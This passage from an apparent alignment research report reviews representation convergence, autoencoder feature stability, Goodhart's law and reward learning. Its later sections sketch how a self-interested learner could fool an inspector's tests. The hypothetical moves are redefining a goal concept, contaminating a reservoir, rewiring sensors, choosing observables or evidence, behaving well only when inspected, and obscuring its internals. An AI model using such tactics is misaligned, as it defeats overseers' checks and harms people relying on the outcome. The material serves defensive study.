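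Even networks with the same inputs can arrange them differently. In one pair of image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained, the first put trucks between cars and ships, and the second put them between cars and horses. The classifiers had almost the same test loss, but their representations scored only 0.55 out of 1 on a similarity measure that ignores linear re-encoding. However, their predictions also differed considerably, so the theorem didn't guarantee a match. In simpler experiments, wider networks had more similar predictions and representations, which is some reason to expect larger learners to agree more.

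*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a conceptual critique, argues that similar structure isn't enough to determine what a representation is about. Similar structure can't settle whether a representation means one thing or means "that thing or some other thing", which philosophers call the disjunction problem. The self-serving reading of "clean" is such a disjunction, since it covers water that is clean or full of chemicals. Two networks could both have learned that reading and match perfectly.

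### Where the agreement comes from

Networks may resemble each other because of their architecture rather than anything they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. But *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which supports convergence, found almost no similarity between untrained networks by its own measure, so how much the architecture contributes depends on what is measured.

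The training method can also produce agreement. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang study simplified networks whose layers are all linear. They prove that two such networks with different widths, depths and training data will learn the same representation up to a rotation if both use stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches. In this model, fitting the data well doesn't explain the agreement by itself, because most solutions that fit equally well don't have this property. The noise in the training steps pushes training towards the solutions that do. The result can fail if the networks train on all their data at once or if their data are unrelated.

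Shared data are the hardest explanation to rule out. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data would be enough to produce the broad agreement they found. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* concedes that today's largest models can't be trained on completely independent data, and that nobody has fully separated the effect of shared data from that of a shared world. Using images for one network and text for the other helps only partly, because people chose what to photograph and then wrote the captions.

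The uniqueness theorem applies regardless of where the probabilities come from. If two learners model the same texts, a natural latent over those texts could reflect a convention among writers. Such a latent may be enough for communicating with people who share the convention, but it is weaker evidence that a goal's concept will survive new discoveries, because those would come from data the earlier networks didn't have.

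### The effect of earlier training

A goal pointer also needs its concept to last while a single network keeps learning. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, ran a related experiment on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. It compared whole representations and did not follow a single concept. Each pair of networks started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then received identical training on all ten digits.

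In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, and both were at least 97%. Their representations still differed by 0.139 on average, on a scale where zero means perfect CKA, and they gave different answers for about 3% of images. Mutlu trained five pairs for longer. After 50,000 updates, the order of the early training material still affected their representations, which differed by 0.190 on average, while the accuracy gap was only 0.18 percentage points.

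However, the concepts themselves seem to have survived. Mutlu trained new linear classifiers to identify the digits from each network's representation. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the average difference in accuracy between the two histories was 0.09 percentage points. A change in the geometry around a concept therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is gone. But these networks were trained on labelled digits throughout, and a goal's concept may have no such labels to preserve it.

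### Features that recur when the seed changes

To test a concept, an inspector first has to find it in the network. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the original network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. People can often say what a feature responds to, such as a topic or a grammatical role. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders for the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, even though they differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights.

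In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature pointing in a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Training the autoencoders for much longer reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

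Removing the stable features also harms the language model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, which mostly respond to punctuation or fragments of words. As a check, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable there, but an automated method could still produce plausible explanations for them. So a plausible explanation of a feature isn't good evidence that the network has learned a concept.

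All 96 autoencoders describe the same network, so the network may have a concept even if the corresponding feature doesn't recur. As a group, the unstable features cover much the same part of the network's activity in every run, but each run divides it up differently. This resembles Eisenstat's agreement theorem, which fixes a bundle of latents but not the variables inside it. If a goal pointer used an unstable feature, retraining the autoencoder could make the concept appear to change while the network stayed the same. A stable feature avoids this problem, but it could still be a coarsening of the concept the inspector wants, or something correlated with it.

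### The intended concept or a correlated one

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this on about 383,000 generated sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They made some concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together, then trained autoencoders and other tools on the activity of two small language models. If a tool has found the true concept, its best feature should track that concept equally well however strongly the concepts are correlated.

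Most tools did worse once the correlation between the two concepts exceeded 0.5, including probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples. One type of autoencoder continued to perform well until the two concepts always occurred together. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and at least ten features were needed to capture most of the available information.

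Mueller and colleagues also changed the features' activity to see the effect on the model's output. Changing one feature usually affected several concepts, even when the autoencoder was trained on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated. A feature can therefore be a good indicator of one concept without giving separate control over it, which matters if a goal pointer is supposed to influence what a system does.

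In the reservoir, the old concept "clean" and the self-serving reading correlate at 0.58, which is in the range where most of these tools got worse. An inspector might find a feature that seems to mean "clean" but means "not bacterial". Mueller and colleagues found that probes did better than autoencoders overall, so an inspector who knows which concept to look for should probably train a probe on labelled examples. Those examples need to include chemically contaminated water, where the two readings differ.

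### Estimating what two observables share

Another approach is to learn the shared information directly. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, built a network that searches for the largest redundant latent over two observables, such as two pictures of an object. It encodes each picture as a common part and a private part, then reconstructs both pictures from these codes. Training minimises

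$$\text{reconstruction error}+\lambda D+\beta_c R_c+\beta_u R_u.$$

Here $D$ is the divergence between the common codes from the two pictures, so a large $\lambda$ makes those codes nearly the same. $R_c$ and $R_u$ measure how much information the common and private codes contain. Training penalizes private information more heavily ($\beta_u>\beta_c$), which pushes shared information into the common code.

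In one test, pairs of computer-generated pictures had the same shape, size and viewing angle, but independent colours for the floor, wall and object. The method correctly separated the shared properties from the colours. The shared properties are an exact natural latent, because either picture determines them and nothing else connects the two. Kleinman and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible network would recover the common information as a whole, but it may still mix together the individual properties within it.

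Kleinman and colleagues allow the codes to be random, but this doesn't solve the problem of noisy observables if the two codes must match exactly. Under that requirement, the code would contain no information if one panel were wrong even 1% of the time, just as the Gács-Körner information falls to zero. In practice $\lambda$ is finite, so the two codes can differ slightly, but what the network finds then depends on the chosen penalties. The estimated amount of information is also neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true amount.

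Later work has done more to extend the method's uses than to solve this problem. *Towards the Generalization of Multi-view Learning* (2025) uses a definition with random codes to derive limits on how much worse such methods can perform on new data. *Towards Comprehensive Information-theoretic Multi-view Learning* (2025) handles more than two observables and keeps information that only one of them contains, since a task may depend on it. The review *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) still treats the Gács-Körner measure's inability to detect noisy shared information as a fundamental limitation.

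Once an inspector has found a concept, its redundancy should be fairly easy to test by training a classifier to predict the concept from one observable alone. Apart from sampling error, the classifier's average loss in bits can't be lower than the redundancy error, so a small loss would show that the redundancy error is small.

Mediation is harder to test, because images and long texts can depend on each other in so many ways, and the usual estimators give only a lower bound on the dependence a concept leaves unexplained. Such an estimator could expose the self-serving reading of "clean" by detecting part of its 0.69-bit error. But a low estimate wouldn't show that a concept mediates well, since the estimator might have missed some of the dependence. Both tests would also need samples from the learner's own model, whose probabilities may differ from those in its training data.

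## How a learner could use the freedom that remains

Most of the errors discussed so far were accidents of noise or training. A learner that gained from a favourable reading, and knew how an inspector would test its concepts, could choose its errors. It could also pick the data for the test, change the world that produces the data, or decide what to find out. Published work covers Goodhart's law and the hazards of learning a goal while pursuing it. The reservoir cases below, and the judgments about what mediation and redundancy would expose in them, are this report's inferences.

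### Errors in rare cases

The uniqueness theorem limits only the average error, so a learner can still choose where its errors fall. If a yes/no concept applies half the time and the tolerance is 0.12 bits, the figure for Carol's coin, a learner can flip the answer at random in about 1.6% of cases. If it only changes "contaminated" to "clean", it can do so in about 2% of cases. For noisy concepts, an inspector would have to tolerate more, because the constants proved so far are loose.

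Suppose the reservoir is clean half the time, contains a solvent 2% of the time and has other contaminants the remaining 48%. The old panels report solvent as contamination, but the system redefines "clean" to include water with solvent in it. Over the old panels, the new concept has a mediation error of 0.12 bits and leaves 0.12 bits of the old concept unknown, so it narrowly passes. The system then pours solvent into the reservoir every day, so the water always counts as clean under the new concept even though it is always contaminated.

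Repeating the test afterwards may not help. If the water contained solvent half the time and was clean otherwise, the mediation error would be 1 bit. But once the water always contains solvent, the panels' readings never change, so there is no correlation left to explain and every error is zero.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind it. In the regressional kind, the measure is just an imperfect proxy for the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. Pouring in solvent is an example of the extremal kind, in which optimisation pushes a system out of the range where the measure and the goal were correlated.

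The harm depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, the measure stays useful for a long time. If very large discrepancies are common enough (a heavy tail), selecting the options with the highest measure can make the goal worse. For heavy tails, the paper suggests a rule of thumb: safely picking the top 1% of options requires a correlation of 0.99995 between measure and goal. The old and new concepts of "clean" have a correlation of 0.96, so the rule would allow picking the top 29% but no smaller share. The rule is a rough guide here, because a yes/no concept can't be wrong by more than one step.

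In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the common method of training language models by rewarding outputs that a learned scoring model rates highly and penalising Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model. They prove that if the scoring errors have a heavy tail, a policy can get an enormous score with almost no divergence and no real improvement. For example, suppose a score exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, so that its average is 2. Raising the chance of a score above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 lifts the average to about 22 but adds only 0.0002 bits of divergence. A bounded score rules this out, so a yes/no "clean" is safer than an open-ended purity score. The two open-source scoring models they examined also seemed to have light tails.

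However, their proof that light-tailed errors are safe assumes that the errors are independent of the true goal. A self-interested learner would break this assumption first, since it would put its errors where they benefit it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and find that bell-curve errors remain fairly harmless. But they also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the error tends to be largest where the goal is lowest, and the goal falls to its minimum as the measure rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that proofs of this kind cover only specific families of distributions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) likewise warns that its experimental measurements might not extend to models that can manipulate the measure on purpose.

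The best reply is to limit how far the system can move the world from the conditions under which the inspector tested the concept. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the observation that people choose a measure because it tracks the goal under ordinary behaviour. Average speed, for instance, is a reasonable measure of good traffic until self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps so that the highway flows freely. Their remedy penalises the chi-squared divergence between the states the system visits and the states an ordinary policy visits:

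$$\chi^2=\sum_s\frac{\mu(s)^2}{\mu_0(s)}-1,$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the two sets of probabilities. In all five of their simulated tasks, optimising the measure without a penalty did worse than the ordinary policy, and optimising with this penalty did better.

Chi-squared divergence penalizes visits to rare states much more heavily than Kullback-Leibler divergence does. Filling the reservoir with solvent has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only 5.6 bits, far less than the 50 bits between the two learners in the channel example, but a chi-squared divergence of 49. If the solvent had occurred one time in a million, the Kullback-Leibler divergence would be 20 bits and the chi-squared divergence about a million.

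Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the worst case exactly. Measure both scores in standard deviations under ordinary operation. Let $r$ be their correlation and $\Delta$ the rise in the measured score. The true score then changes by at least

$$r\Delta-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\Delta^2}.$$

For the solvent, $r$ and $\Delta$ are both 0.96, and the formula gives $-1$. The true score falls by exactly one standard deviation, from clean half the time to never clean, which is the worst outcome the formula allows. By a similar argument, keeping the chi-squared divergence at or below 1 would limit solvent to 16% of the time.

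Another limit is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best 10% of a trusted set of actions. No outcome can then be more than ten times as likely as under a random pick from the whole set, so solvent would be present at most 20% of the time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports limits of this kind. It proves that a sufficiently capable maximiser causes catastrophe unless its measure contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, but that a cruder measure can still be useful if capabilities are limited enough.

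As Liu and colleagues point out, these guarantees do not constrain the true score in states that have zero probability under the ordinary policy. Seawater posed the same problem for the test of refinement. Averaged conditions therefore miss errors in rare cases. An inspector could expose these errors by checking the concept separately for each kind of water, including kinds that have never occurred, but only with access to the learner's internal variables.

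### Choosing the observables

Suppose each of the new panels gives two readings, one for bacteria and one for chemicals. The inspector treats each panel as one observable. The learner proposes dividing the same four readings differently, grouping the second panel's chemical reading with both of the first panel's readings and leaving the second panel's bacteria reading on its own. The table gives each concept's mediation error and the larger of its redundancy errors, in bits.

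| Concept | Panels kept whole: mediation | Panels kept whole: redundancy | One reading moved: mediation | One reading moved: redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way type $T$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Old concept $C$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Self-serving reading $R$ | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving one reading makes the self-serving concept the unique natural latent. The bacteria reading on its own can't distinguish water containing chemicals from clean water, so any concept that makes this distinction is no longer redundant.

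*Natural Abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's earlier work, prompted a debate about this dependence on the choice of variables. One reply is that some divisions fit physics better than others. Things mostly interact with their neighbours, so it makes little sense to build a variable from widely separated pieces. This rules out the learner's division if the panels are far apart, but the learner could take the easier option of leaving out both chemical readings and comparing the panels on bacteria alone. Each observable would then be an ordinary local measurement, and $R$ would again be natural.

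The inspector can prevent both moves by fixing the observables and their division before anyone knows which reading would be advantageous. That is hard to maintain for a system that keeps acquiring new instruments. The inspector could instead fix only the list of readings and require a concept to be natural over most ways of dividing them into two groups. With two panels, this doesn't help, because $T$ and $R$ are each natural over only two of the seven divisions. It works much better with more panels.

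| Panels | Possible divisions | $T$ is natural over | $R$ is natural over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 127 | 98 | 14 |
| 10 | 524,287 | 522,242 | 1,022 |

$T$ is natural whenever both groups contain at least one reading of each kind, and with ten panels almost every division meets this condition. $R$ is natural only if all the chemical readings fall in the same group, which is very unlikely with that many panels. So if there are many measurements of each fact, the inspector can leave the division open but must fix the list of readings. If the learner could delete every chemical reading, $R$ would be natural over every division of the rest.

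Testing for mediation and redundancy therefore exposes this move if the inspector chooses the observables, but not if the learner does. Either way, the inspector has to compare the refined concept with the old one.

### Changing the world to suit a concept

A learner can also make a concept natural by changing what the observables have in common. The concept with a private flag, which counted water as clean whenever panel 1's digit was 1, failed redundancy only because panel 2 carried no information about that digit.

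Suppose the system now connects both panels to the same source of electronic noise, so that their digits always match. Either panel then determines the flag, and the concept that includes it has no error. The honest three-way type fails mediation by 1 bit, because it doesn't explain why the digits agree. The system can satisfy its goal completely by holding the digit at 1. The flagged concept still contains all of the old one, so comparing the two doesn't expose the redefinition either.

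An inspector with logs from before the rewiring would catch this, because the digits in those logs don't match. The rule that goals may only get harder would also catch it, because contaminated water now sometimes counts as clean.

Testing a concept against old logs won't expose a redefinition if the system changes what the concept refers to without changing the concept itself. Suppose "clean" has always meant whatever condition the two panels both detect. The system installs a small tank of water and pipes it to both panels. The tank is clean three-quarters of the time, whatever happens in the reservoir. The concept passes every test on the old logs because the panels were sampling the reservoir then. It also passes on new readings because the tank's condition is now an exact natural latent. The reservoir's condition, which the goal was meant to track, now has a mediation error of 0.81 bits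 and can't be recovered from either panel.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly criticise testing algorithms on fixed datasets, because such tests can't show what happens when an algorithm changes its own environment. Their example is a simulated recommender system that alters its user's preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues include a task closer to the tank, in which a robot has to water tomatoes but also scores well by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Optimising that score alone reduced the true reward from 5.86 to 2.35, while adding the chi-squared penalty raised it to 9.17. The penalty works here because an ordinary robot seldom stands in the sprinkler. It would work on the tank for the same reason, provided the list of states included the pipes.

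A commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests that a measure of distance between models should account for interventions, so that two models count as similar if they recommend similar actions. "The reservoir is clean" and "the water at the panels is clean" were equivalent in everything the old panels recorded, but they stop being equivalent as soon as someone moves a pipe. An inspector would find out which of the two the system's goal pointer used by using the system's model to predict the effect of moving the pipes.

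That requires access to internal variables. A system that planned the tank in advance probably represents the tank and the reservoir separately, since it had to foresee that the trick would work, but a system that found the trick by trial and error might not. Without such access, the inspector needs an observable that the system can't influence. If a clinic's reports used to share 1 bit of information with the panels and now share none, something has changed, although the inspector can't tell what from the reports.

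### Choosing which evidence to gather

A learner can also steer its concept by choosing what to observe, even if it leaves the world alone and updates honestly on everything it sees. Suppose the reservoir system doesn't yet know whether the chemical in the water is harmful. One laboratory tests for illness within a week, and another tests for illness over many years. The system expects the first to find nothing and the second to find harm, and it accepts the answer of whichever laboratory it asks. It asks the first. In the panel and that laboratory's report, only bacteria cause illness, so $R$ is an exact natural latent over them.

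Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse this problem with the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker is easier to succeed at than becoming a doctor. If the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. They call a learning process unriggable if no choice of policy $\pi$ changes the goal that the learner can expect to end up with, so that

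$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,e(h)$$

is the same for every $\pi$. Here $h$ is a possible history of actions and observations, and $e(h)$ is the average of the goals that the learner considers possible after $h$. A stronger property is being uninfluenceable, which means that the goal depends only on facts about the environment and the learner's job is to discover them.

Their simulated agents behave oddly when these properties fail. One agent knows that its mother will say "banker" but still walks over to ask her, because only a recorded answer counts. It earns 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have earned by going straight to the money. Another knows that both parents will say "doctor", so it never asks. This keeps it officially undecided, so it can take the money and credit itself with 4.9, although its score on the correct goal is $-0.1$. The reservoir system could do the same by never sending a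 sample to the second laboratory.

A learner that follows the rules of probability can still favor a convenient conclusion through its choice of tests if it rounds its belief to a yes or a no. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the chemical is harmless, and will count chemical water as clean once that chance reaches 50%. It picks a test that every harmless chemical passes and that three-sevenths of harmful ones also pass. The chemical then has a 60% chance of passing, and a pass raises the chance that it is harmless to exactly 50%. Every update is correct, yet the learner counts chemical water as clean twice as often as it should. A goal that gave chemical water partial credit, equal to the chance that it was harmless, would remove this incentive. The learner's expected belief after any test equals its belief before the test, so the expected credit would be 30% whichever test it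 picked.

A learner can sometimes exploit even an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess player whose colour and goal both depend on a coin toss. Before the toss, the player can swap the two goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the player now only has to lose at chess, which is much easier than winning.

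Their remedy is to tie the goal to what the learner would have found under a fixed default policy. If an agent is told to pursue whatever goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it has a reason to write the goal itself. Telling it to pursue the goal that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on removes that reason. For the reservoir, the operators could send samples to both laboratories on a fixed schedule and let only those results change what "clean" means. The system could still use any other evidence to make predictions.

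The remedy has drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues think that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the operators would have to settle a great deal beforehand. Somebody also has to define what counts as asking a parent or sending a sample, and a learner could redefine those concepts too, because they are also part of its model.

Checking for mediation and redundancy would not detect selective evidence-gathering, because the convenient concept is natural over the evidence the learner gathered. Repeating the learner's updates on the same evidence would not detect it either. An outside inspector could expose it by commissioning the test that the learner avoided. An inspector who can see inside the learner could check its own forecast of that test. If the system was already confident that the second laboratory would find harm, its definition of "clean"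 should have reflected this before any sample went out for testing.

### Reading the learner's internal variables

If a learner knows about the test, observing its behaviour is a poor substitute for examining its internals. A system pursuing $R$ could remove chemicals whenever it expected an inspection, and its record would then match that of a system pursuing $C$.

Internal access can also mislead, because the latent that an inspector finds may not be the one the goal uses. The inspector could test this by changing the latent and watching the system's plans, for example by setting the water's type to "chemical" inside the model and seeing whether the system prepares to treat it. If it doesn't, the goal doesn't depend on the distinction. Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect that there is something to change, since any latents that explain the panels' agreement must together determine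 $T$. In practice, the edit may be too imprecise, because changing one feature of a real network often changes several concepts at once.

The theorem also allows any encoding. A learner that could influence its own representations might scatter $T$ across thousands of variables, so that recovering it took more computation than the inspector had, and every error would still be zero. The inspector could respond by accepting only concepts that a simple readout can recover. This would also reject some concepts from honest learners, but a learner would have to make its concept readable before its goal could depend on it.
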